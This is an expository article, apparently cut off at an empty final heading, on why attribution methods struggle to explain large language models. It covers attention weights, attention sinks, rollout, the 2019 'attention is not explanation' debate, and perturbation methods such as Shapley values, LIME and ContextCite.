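# Limits of attribution methods for explaining large language models that hold broad world knowledge

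## What attribution methods do and where a language model keeps what it knows

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Large models have tens or hundreds of billions of them. An attribution method scores each part of an input, or each part of a model, for its contribution to one output. For a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, such a method gives each word in a review a score, and "dreadful" will probably get a large one.

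With a film review, nearly all the evidence for the verdict is in the review. A language model can also answer questions whose answers the user never typed. In-context information is whatever the prompt supplies, including documents pasted in by a user or a search tool. In-weight knowledge is what the model acquired in training and holds in its parameters. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) uses roughly these terms, while *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) calls the two "contextual" and "parametric". Researchers disagree about how much word scores can explain when in-weight knowledge is involved.

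### One prompt through a transformer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a language model completes with "German". The prompt has a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and a single answer that anyone can check.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of similar layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. The text first becomes a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a less common name such as "Pietro Mennea" falls into four pieces. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at token position i after layer ℓ is the hidden state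 h(i, ℓ), and every layer changes it by addition:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP layer (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron").

Attention heads are parallel units that move information between token positions, and nothing else in the network does so. For each position i, a head computes an attention weight for every position j up to and including i:

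weight(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √(d/H) ]

The vectors q and k are two learned projections of the hidden states, d is the length of a hidden state, and H is the number of heads. The softmax function turns the raw products into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to sum a third projection of the hidden states and adds the result to position i. At the last token of the example, "is", a head might give "Merkel" a weight of 0.6 and divide the rest among the other words.

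The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one large matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think these matrices hold much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state at "is" with every entry in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in the models that Geva and colleagues studied. This gives each entry a raw score, called a logit. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "German" gets the highest probability.

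Geva and colleagues propose that the model arrives at "German" in three steps. Early MLP layers add many things associated with Merkel to the hidden state at the end of the subject, here "Merkel". Information about the relation moves to the final position. Attention heads in later layers then extract the one attribute that fits the relation. The researchers tested this by disabling parts of two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. Cancelling a run of early MLP layers in GPT-2 removed about 88% of the subject-related words they could read from the subject's hidden state, compared with less than 30% for cancelling attention. The extraction step appeared in 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, so this route is common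 but not universal.

However, a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish, just as "Angela Merkel" sounds German. They inspected 1,209 prompts used in much of the research on factual recall and judged that 510 probably encourage such shortcuts, while 365 concern facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. As a control, they use synthetic names that sound similar, because a confident answer about a person who does not exist cannot come from memory of that person.

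The prompt doesn't contain the word "German". The weights hold the link to "German", whether from Merkel in particular or from names like hers. That link may well be a distributed representation, in which each item is spread over many units and each unit helps encode many items. Hochman and colleagues find single facts spread over several layers, though *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) argues for localised neurons tied to single entities.

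### Three questions about one answer

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they score parts of the input, components of the model, or examples in the training data. So someone who asks why the model answered "German" may want to know which words or which internal parts mattered, or where the knowledge came from.

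It is easy to start testing which words in the prompt affect the answer. Replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Bill Gates" changes the answer to "English", so the name matters. Identifying the internal parts involved requires experiments like those of Geva and colleagues, which disable or replace something inside the network. Tracing the origin of the knowledge means determining whether the answer came from the prompt or the weights and, if it came from the weights, which training texts put it there.

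A score over the words of the prompt cannot settle the matter of origin, and the reason is visible in the form that most such scores take. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of these methods, describe an additive explanation as one that treats the output as a sum of separate scores, one for each input part. Write f(x) for the model's output on the actual prompt, say the logit of "German", and f(x′) for its output on a reference prompt, perhaps one with the words blanked out. The scores φ₁ to φ_d of the d words should then satisfy

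φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Both terms on the right use the same weights. The weights determine f, but the sum has no entry for them, so the whole difference is attributed to the words. "Merkel" may receive most of it, and correctly so, since the model doesn't answer "German" without the name. The score shows that the answer depends on the name. It would look much the same if the model had stored a fact about Merkel, had only learned to match names to languages, or had taken the answer from a sentence about her earlier in the prompt, though that sentence might then receive some of the credit.

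Scores for a model's internal parts, such as neurons, come closer to explaining its knowledge because those parts hold it, but they don't identify the text that taught it. The most direct way to test a text's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Researchers can't feasibly do this for each of billions of texts, so they approximate. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that scoring training examples and scoring neurons led to different explanations of the knowledge behind a prediction.

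The narrower question of whether a model drew on its prompt or its weights seems easier to answer from its hidden states. Brink and colleagues trained small classifiers on hidden states to tell whether a model had taken a name from a passage in its prompt or from its weights. These classifiers reached a macro-F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, whereas classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. Most of the usable information about the source was therefore in the hidden states.

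### The families of methods

The methods fall into five broad families, which overlap in practice.

- Attention-based methods take the attention weights, from one head or combined over many, as a measure of how much each token counted.
- Perturbation-based methods remove, mask or replace words, run the model again and score the words by the change in output; some fit a surrogate model, a simple and usually linear model, to many such runs and read its coefficients as the explanation.
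- Gradient-based methods use calculus to find how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in each token's vector.
- Component-based methods do to neurons, heads or whole layers what the other families do to words, often by swapping in an activation from a different run.
- Feature-based methods train an additional network to break hidden states into features, meaning directions or learned units that stand for a recognisable property such as "German-speaking", and then follow those through the computation.

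Much of the literature also uses "feature" for a part of the input, so "feature attribution" usually means scores for words. Zhang and colleagues stress that the same few techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) recur whether a method scores inputs, components or training data. A weakness in one technique can therefore affect more than one kind of attribution.

An explanation from any family of attribution methods can be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. For example, a display that highlights "mother tongue" and "Merkel" looks right to anyone who can read the prompt, but it doesn't prove that the model remembered a fact about Merkel, because a guess from the sound of her name could produce the same display. Different tests of faithfulness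 can rank the same methods differently.

### What makes language models harder than classifiers

Sarpong and Commey treat attribution for large language models as an open problem and list four difficulties. One is deciding what counts as the prediction. A classifier scores a fixed set of labels, but a language model produces a sequence, so a method may explain the logit of one token, the probability of a whole sentence, or whether the answer was correct. This difficulty is easy to miss with the Merkel prompt because one word completes it. If the model instead writes "German, although she also speaks fluent Russian", the words that matter for "German" may differ from those that matter for "Russian". The same prompt can also produce different text from run to run when the model samples its words at random.

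Users of attribution methods must also choose which parts of the input to score. These can be tokens, words, phrases, sentences, retrieved documents or the operator's standing instructions, and scores at one level do not translate simply into scores at another. For example, if "Angela" and "Merkel" are scored separately and either name alone is enough for the model to produce "German", removing one at a time will make both look unimportant.

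The computation required is the most concrete of the four. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages the effect of adding a word over all possible subsets of the other words. The seven words of the Merkel prompt have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, which is manageable. Twenty words have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty words. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method that adds up the model's sensitivity in steps between a reference input and the real one, needs a forward and a backward pass for each step, and Sarpong and Commey's worked example for an image classifier takes 200 steps. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that such methods become impractical for models with billions of parameters. Many commercial models are also accessible only through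 a text interface, which rules out methods that need gradients or weights.

The remaining difficulty arises with prompts that include a few solved examples for the model to imitate. An explanation may then have to credit a whole example for showing what sort of answer is wanted, even though the example contains nothing about the subject of the question. Sarpong and Commey see no obvious counterpart to this in the older methods.

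### The dispute over word scores

Some researchers take these difficulties as signs that word scores are too reductive for models of this size. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, a position paper, describes displays of highlighted input as "restricted interfaces" and argues for explanations in ordinary language that a user can question further. It also observes that nobody can inspect each unit of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The paper acknowledges that its own remedy has a serious weakness, because a model can make up an explanation as easily as it makes up a fact. Zhao and colleagues add a more technical complaint, that removing words one at a time assumes the words act independently. This assumption plainly fails in the Merkel prompt, where "mother tongue" leads to "German" only alongside the right name.

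Sarpong and Commey argue that word scores often answer a narrow question well, and that all their known failures come from using them to answer questions they weren't designed for. They separate "what features mattered for this prediction?" from "what does the model compute?", and leave the second to research on internal mechanisms. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and respond that the methods were often measuring different things. This can happen when methods compare the prompt with different references. Suppose a model answers "German" to a prompt about someone's mother tongue. If the reference is "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", the words "mother tongue" are the same in both prompts and score zero under one of the standard rules. If the reference is a blank prompt,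 they may get a large score. Both results are correct, because the first explains why the model answered "German" rather than "English", and the second explains why it answered "German" rather than whatever it produces from a blank prompt.

For some jobs, the narrow question of which part of the input changed the output is the right one. For example, if a model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, an investigator wants to know which passage changed the output, and that passage is in the input.

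The defence is sound, but it relies on people reading the scores as narrowly as the methods define them. Trinh and colleagues show how hard that is by separating two senses of "contribute": whether a passage's text affects the response, and whether its knowledge supports the response. The sentence "Angela Merkel grew up speaking German", placed before the example prompt, fully supports the answer. But a model that already has the fact in its weights will answer "German" with or without the sentence, so a removal-based method may score it near zero, the same as a sentence about the weather.

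## What attention weights show and what they leave out

A transformer produces attention weights for every prompt simply by running. At the last word of "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", each head has one weight for every token in the prompt. These weights look like a ready-made set of scores, and researchers have displayed them as explanations since the early translation models that used attention. What a weight means, however, depends on the rest of the head's arithmetic, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write as a sum over the n tokens that position i can see:

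output(i) = α(i, 1) · f(x₁) + α(i, 2) · f(x₂) + … + α(i, n) · f(xₙ)

Here α(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, which the head computes from its query (q) and key (k) vectors. The hidden state entering the layer at position j is xⱼ. The function f multiplies xⱼ by two learned matrices to produce the vector that the head would write into position i if it gave position j all its weight.

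An attention weight of 0.6 from "is" to "Merkel" means that one head, at one layer, multiplies the value vector from the "Merkel" position by 0.6 before adding it to a sum. The weight doesn't show why the head attends there. Explaining that requires tracing the features behind the head's queries and keys.

### The size of what a head moves

An attention head's output is a sum of vectors f(x), one per position, each multiplied by its attention weight. A position's contribution therefore depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose vector has length 0.1, that position contributes a vector of length 0.09. A position with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long, but a heat map of the weights would show the first position as more important.

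Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their average, so for most words the weights are not badly misleading. But in the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The difference was largest for separators, the tokens that mark where one passage ends. Earlier research had found that BERT's heads give separators very large weights, yet changing those weights barely affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these large weights tend to occur where the separators' vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also gives common words less influence by making their vectors shorter. A word's rarity had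 a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight.

One fix is to score each position by the length of the whole term, α · f(x), which accounts for the size of the vector a head moves. In a German-to-English translation system, these scores matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did. But length doesn't capture direction, so two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector may do nothing to raise the logit of "German".

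### Attention sinks

In large language models, the first token often gets the largest attention weight, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is usually a special token that marks the start of the text and carries little meaning. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in three models from one family that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average.

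| Model | Attention heads | Heads giving the first token over 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

These figures are shares of heads, and their trend with model size depends partly on the strict threshold. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a threshold of 0.3 and found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters. Larger models had clearly more sinks in only one of the five model families they compared. Sinks also appeared when the researchers fed the models random tokens, so they don't depend on meaningful text.

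One reason for sinks is that softmax weights must add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to move still has to put its weight somewhere, and weight on the first token adds little to the head's output because that token's value vectors are unusually short. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention that lacks the sum-to-1 rule, no sinks appeared. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token and moves almost nothing.

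Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends the hidden states of different positions, and after many layers the states could become too similar to be useful. Their mathematical bound on how much one token can affect another adds up all the paths between them through the layers, weighting each path by the product of its attention weights. Attention to the sink leaves less weight for those paths. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the hidden states when they had removed the start token. They also trained small models and found that sinks were almost absent with 128-token texts and became common with longer ones, as their argument implies.

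The Gemma test is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the start token can damage a model in other ways. In one of the small models, which had always seen that token in training, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also describes a disagreement about what sinks do. Some researchers see the sink as an empty position for idle heads, while others think the model stores information there to use later. On the second account, a large weight on the first token could matter to the answer.

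*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how the first position becomes an attention sink in Llama models. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is unmixed, whereas later positions average many vectors that partly cancel. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the output had a length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the position 64 tokens later. The MLP layers of the first two blocks amplify this difference into a very long vector with a fixed direction, which heads in later layers can easily detect. Removing the start token reduced the share of heads above a threshold of 0.3 only from 93.7% to 89.4%, because whichever token came first became the sink instead. In Mistral 7B, the same removal cut the share from 87.5% to 1.9%, so that model's sink depends on the start token.

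GPT-2 forms an attention sink at the first position through a different mechanism. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average. Blanking out the first token's content left this at 56.1%. Replacing the learned vector that marks the first position with the one for the second position cut it to 1.7%. The mechanism also relies on a learned bias in the queries, which many other models with sinks don't have.

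Some newer designs add a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes one reason for an attention sink. Measurement is also less uniform across recent models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) had to use a different measure of sinks for GPT-OSS and found no single layer where they persistently form in Qwen3.6. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including unusually large activations and heads that are inactive on some inputs.

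Hiding the first token and rescaling the other weights makes a heat map easier to read, but it can exaggerate the role of an idle head. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and "Merkel" has 0.06, rescaling raises the weight on "Merkel" to 0.6. The map then looks the same as that of a head that gave "Merkel" most of its attention before rescaling.

### Different weights with the same output

Even without an attention sink, part of an attention pattern may have no effect on the head's output. For example, suppose a head's vectors f(x) are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give an output of 1, so the output is not enough to tell which pattern the head used.

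Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can give exactly the same output whenever the sequence is sufficiently longer than the head dimension dₕ, the length of the vectors inside one head. If the vectors f(x₁) to f(xₙ) are the rows of a matrix T, the head's output is the row of weights multiplied by T. These vectors all pass through a space with only dₕ dimensions, so the rank of T is at most dₕ. With 1,000 tokens and a head dimension of 128, the 1,000 weights can therefore change in at least 1,000 − 128 = 872 independent directions without affecting the output. At least 871 remain when the weights must still add up to 1. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive, and infinitely many valid patterns give the same output.

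The proof shows only that in a long prompt, some of the variation in a heat map can be irrelevant to the head's output. For a given prompt, the model still computes one definite pattern from its queries and keys, and it would not produce the alternatives. An alternative may not look very different either, since weights close to zero leave little room for change. The proof also doesn't apply to short prompts such as the Merkel example, which has far fewer than 128 tokens. In a model that processes text from left to right, it doesn't apply to the early positions of a long prompt either, because they can attend to too few tokens.

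Brunner and colleagues therefore propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the attention pattern that T cancels. If the values are again 0, 1 and 2, a head with weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) outputs 0.03. Its effective attention is (0, 0.006, 0.012), which produces the same output but gives the first token no weight, because its value is zero. In BERT, this correction removed the peak of attention on separators in the middle layers. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than BERT's head dimension of 64 and diverged as texts grew longer.

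Effective attention restores the link between the weights and the head's output, but its values can be negative and need not add up to 1. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) proposed a variant called efficient attention, whose weights do add up to 1. They argue that these weights can never be negative, but in the three-token example their projection turns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). The projection also leaves most of the weight on a token that contributes nothing.

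### What a position stands for in deeper layers

An attention heat map labels its rows and columns with the words of the prompt. Those labels are accurate at the first layer, where each hidden state comes from one token. By the second layer, every position also holds whatever the first layer's heads moved there, so a weight on the position labeled "Merkel" applies to a mixture of information from that token and others.

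Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden state in BERT. A token's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. The token usually remained the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

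Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues conclude in *LLMs Explain't* (January 2026) that this mixing undermines attention-based explanation. They had hoped to find relations such as the one between "Labradoodle" and "dog" in attention maps, but they report that by the middle layers the similarity between a token's hidden state and its original vector had "dropped substantially". They give no figures for this part of the study, so the size of the drop is unknown. In a more telling check, they shuffled the token vectors or added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. A sensible-looking map is therefore poor evidence of a real relation.

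The 2019 results suggest a more moderate conclusion about the mixing itself. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to convert BERT's hidden states back into the original token vectors, then looked for the closest match within the same sentence. In the last layer, this identified the right token 93% of the time. Without a trained map, the matches became steadily worse after the fourth layer. The falling similarity to the original vector that Abdelhalim and colleagues describe is therefore compatible with the token's identity surviving in a changed form. However, Brunner and colleagues tested one fairly small model on sentences averaging 58 tokens. A hidden state can also remain recognisable as "Merkel" while most of its content comes from elsewhere.

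Attention rollout tries to follow the mixing back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each layer into one matrix of weights, W. Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so they mix W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part that stays in place:

A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

rollout(ℓ) = A(ℓ) · rollout(ℓ − 1)

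If "is" gives "Merkel" a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and "Merkel" gives "Angela" 0.5 in the first, rollout halves both weights to account for the residual connections. The path from "Angela" to "is" through "Merkel" then has a weight of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Rollout adds up these products over all paths between two positions. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow through the network.

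Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each word. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller in a larger model that classified film reviews, where the correlation with gradient scores rose from 0.09 for raw attention to 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

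The model in the main test could attend to tokens in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in left-to-right models, rollout will favour early tokens unless users correct for it. Sinks make this worse, as the GPT-2 figures show. If every layer sends 56.3% of its attention to the first position, rollout moves about 28% of the remaining weight there at each layer. The weight stays there because the first position attends only to itself. After the eight layers that Ran-Milo and colleagues measured, the first token would have more than 90% of the total.

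*AtMan* (2023), which introduces a competing method based on altering attention, adapted rollout to a generative model and found it far less accurate. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. Attention flow required too much computation to test on large models. Rollout traces information back to the input, but only along the paths that run through attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states develop.

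### The layers that attention weights omit

None of these repairs accounts for the MLP layers, which seem to contribute much of the model's answer to the Merkel prompt. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, these layers supplied most of what a later attention head could extract about the subject.

An attention head might give a weight of 0.6 to the name in two prompts, one about Merkel and one about a person about whom the model has stored no facts. The head could retrieve "German-speaking" from the name's hidden state in the first prompt, but the hidden state in the second would contain no such information. The attention weights would be identical even though earlier MLP layers had written different information into the two hidden states. Value norms might show that the two vectors differ in length, but not that one of them contains a fact about a language.

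Attention weights are the same for every possible answer, because the model computes the logits of "German", "Polish" and all other tokens in a single pass. A heat map of the weights therefore can't explain why the model chose "German" over "Polish". Attention rollout has the same limitation because it doesn't use the output. Some of the attention on the map may even have made the chosen word less likely.

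### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated these problems before studying most of them in transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and carries information from each word to the next. A single attention layer then combines the network's hidden states into one vector for the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions.

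In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on leaving the word out. Agreement was weak for IMDb film reviews, where the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leaving words out. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that agreement was weak because the LSTM's hidden states already mix information from many words before attention is applied.

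Jain and Wallace then tried to change the attention weights without changing the prediction, sometimes by shuffling them and sometimes by searching for a pattern as different as possible. For one negative review, shifting the emphasis from "waste" to "was" left the network's output at 0.01, a confident negative. Such alternatives were easy to find for most tasks, with the main exception of diagnosing diabetes, where positive cases probably depended on a few telltale words. They concluded that a heat map of attention can't be taken as the reason for a prediction, although they acknowledged that gradients and word removal are not a ground truth either.

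Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative patterns. Jain and Wallace had overridden the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. The classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 words to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

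Their reply included four tests. In the first, they gave every word an equal weight to check whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those tasks as uninformative. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention patterns vary with the starting point alone. The patterns were stable for short film reviews from the SST collection but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative patterns that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

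Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. The results partly supported Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, one such network scored 0.905, compared with the original's 0.902, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Across the tasks, however, when the trained networks' weights moved as far from the original as the hand-made alternatives had, their predictions generally changed more.

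In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the attention weights contain information that another model can use. They built a simple network that processes each word in isolation and imposed various attention weights on it. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
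| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with those it learned for itself, so the LSTM's weights do pick out informative words. The imitating network's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The anaemia data are an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to class imbalance and a few very indicative words. Together, the two papers show that attention weights can carry information about which words matter without being the only pattern, or the true one, behind a prediction.

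How far this applies to current language models is uncertain, because both papers studied recurrent networks. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that text classification may be a poor test case because attention matters so little there. A translation model gets substantially worse when its attention weights are made equal. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so the weights are unlikely to be optional. But a transformer also has dozens of attention layers with MLP layers in between, whereas the LSTM had a single attention layer just before the output. The mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected in their LSTM could therefore occur in many more places.

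Bastings and Filippova think the dispute was about the wrong tool. They see no compelling reason to use attention to find out which input words mattered to a prediction, because it captures only one point in the computation. Gradients and word removal cover the whole path from input to output, including the MLP layers. Researchers still have to measure how faithful any of these scores are on current models, and Bastings and Filippova concede that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense. They also note a problem specific to word removal. A prompt with a missing word may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change for that reason alone.

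## What can be learned from removing words a limited number of times

Unlike attention weights, word removal reflects the model's whole computation, but each altered prompt requires another run. Researchers therefore usually test a tiny share of the possible alterations and estimate the effects of the rest.

### The procedure

Nearly all perturbation methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose the parts to score, such as tokens, sentences or whole documents.
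2. Draw masks. A mask is a list with a 1 for each part that stays in the prompt and a 0 for each part that goes.
3. Run the model on each masked prompt and record a number, usually the probability of the original answer.
4. Turn these numbers into one score per part, either by averaging differences or by fitting a simple model.

If the researcher can read the model's probabilities, they can keep the original answer fixed and only need to compute how probable it is after each masked prompt. If they have only a text interface, they have to generate a new answer each time and measure how similar it is to the original. Answers also vary by chance, so *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) samples many answers to both the original and the altered prompt, and tests whether the difference exceeds this chance variation.

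### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out removes one part at a time. Let N be the full set of n parts, and let v(S) be the probability of the original answer when only the parts in S remain. The score of part i is then

leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

This takes n + 1 runs. It tests each part only in a prompt where all the others are present.

The Shapley value tests each part alongside every possible subset of the others:

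φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of parts in S. If we add the parts to an empty prompt one by one in random order, the fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before part i, so φ(i) is the average change in v when we add part i. An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ subsets, so a common shortcut is to average over a few random orders, which takes about n runs per order.

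### Linear fits to random masks

LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite estimate all the scores together. Each fits a linear surrogate model to the results of many masks z:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

The fit minimizes the sum of π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², sometimes with a penalty for using many parts. Here f(z) is the large model's result for mask z, and π(z) is the weight of that mask. The coefficients w₁ to wₙ are the scores.

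*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which gives more weight to masks that leave the text close to the original. LIME also limits how many words can have a non-zero coefficient, so that a person can read the result. The paper notes that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the original text.

KernelSHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients are estimates of Shapley values:

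π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |z|) · |z| · (n − |z|) ]

In this formula, |z| is the number of parts kept, and C(n, |z|) is the number of masks that keep that many. The fit must also make the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty prompts. The weights favour masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. For a 300-word prompt, a mask drawn in proportion to the weights is about 75 times as likely to remove exactly one word as exactly half.

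*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted this approach to passages that a user or search tool supplies. It usually treats each sentence as one part, keeps it with probability ½ and weights all masks equally. It predicts log[p / (1 − p)] instead of the probability p, because a linear function can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. It fits this function with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many small coefficients to exactly zero.

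In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 runs to find two sentences that accounted for most of the answer. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but LASSO can if most of them are zero. In theory, the number of runs needed grows with k · log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. Doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences raises log(d) by only about 15%. So few runs are enough only if the answer is close to a sum of separate effects from a few sentences.

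| Method | Masks it uses | Usual number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Each part removed once | n + 1 |
| Exact Shapley value | Every subset | 2ⁿ |
| Shapley value from random orders | Parts added one by one | About n per order, often with 25 orders |
| KernelSHAP | Random subsets, mostly very large or very small | 25, 200 or 2,000 |
| LIME | Random subsets, with more weight near the full text | 5,000 in the original timing example |
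| ContextCite | Each part kept half the time | 32 to 256 |

### What a small sample misses

If a 300-word prompt is tested with 100 random masks that each keep a word half the time, even a linear surrogate has 300 coefficients to estimate from 100 results. The prompt also contains 44,850 pairs of words and 4,455,100 triples, any of which could have a joint effect. Both words of a given pair remain in about 25 of the masks, but 100 results can't separate 44,850 possible pair effects unless almost all of them are zero.

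Masks rarely keep longer phrases intact. If a legal question depends on the words "unless the tenant gives notice", a mask keeps all five with probability (½)⁵ = 1/32. About three of the 100 masks keep the whole phrase, and those three remove about half of the other 295 words. The chance that no mask keeps the whole phrase is 4% with 100 masks and 36% with 32. A ten-word phrase stays intact in one of every 1,024 masks on average.

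Scoring the phrase as a single part solves this problem, because half the masks then contain the whole phrase. But the researcher has to know which words belong together before running the test. Methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX instead search for the combinations of words that matter, without testing every one.

### Rankings that change with the random seed

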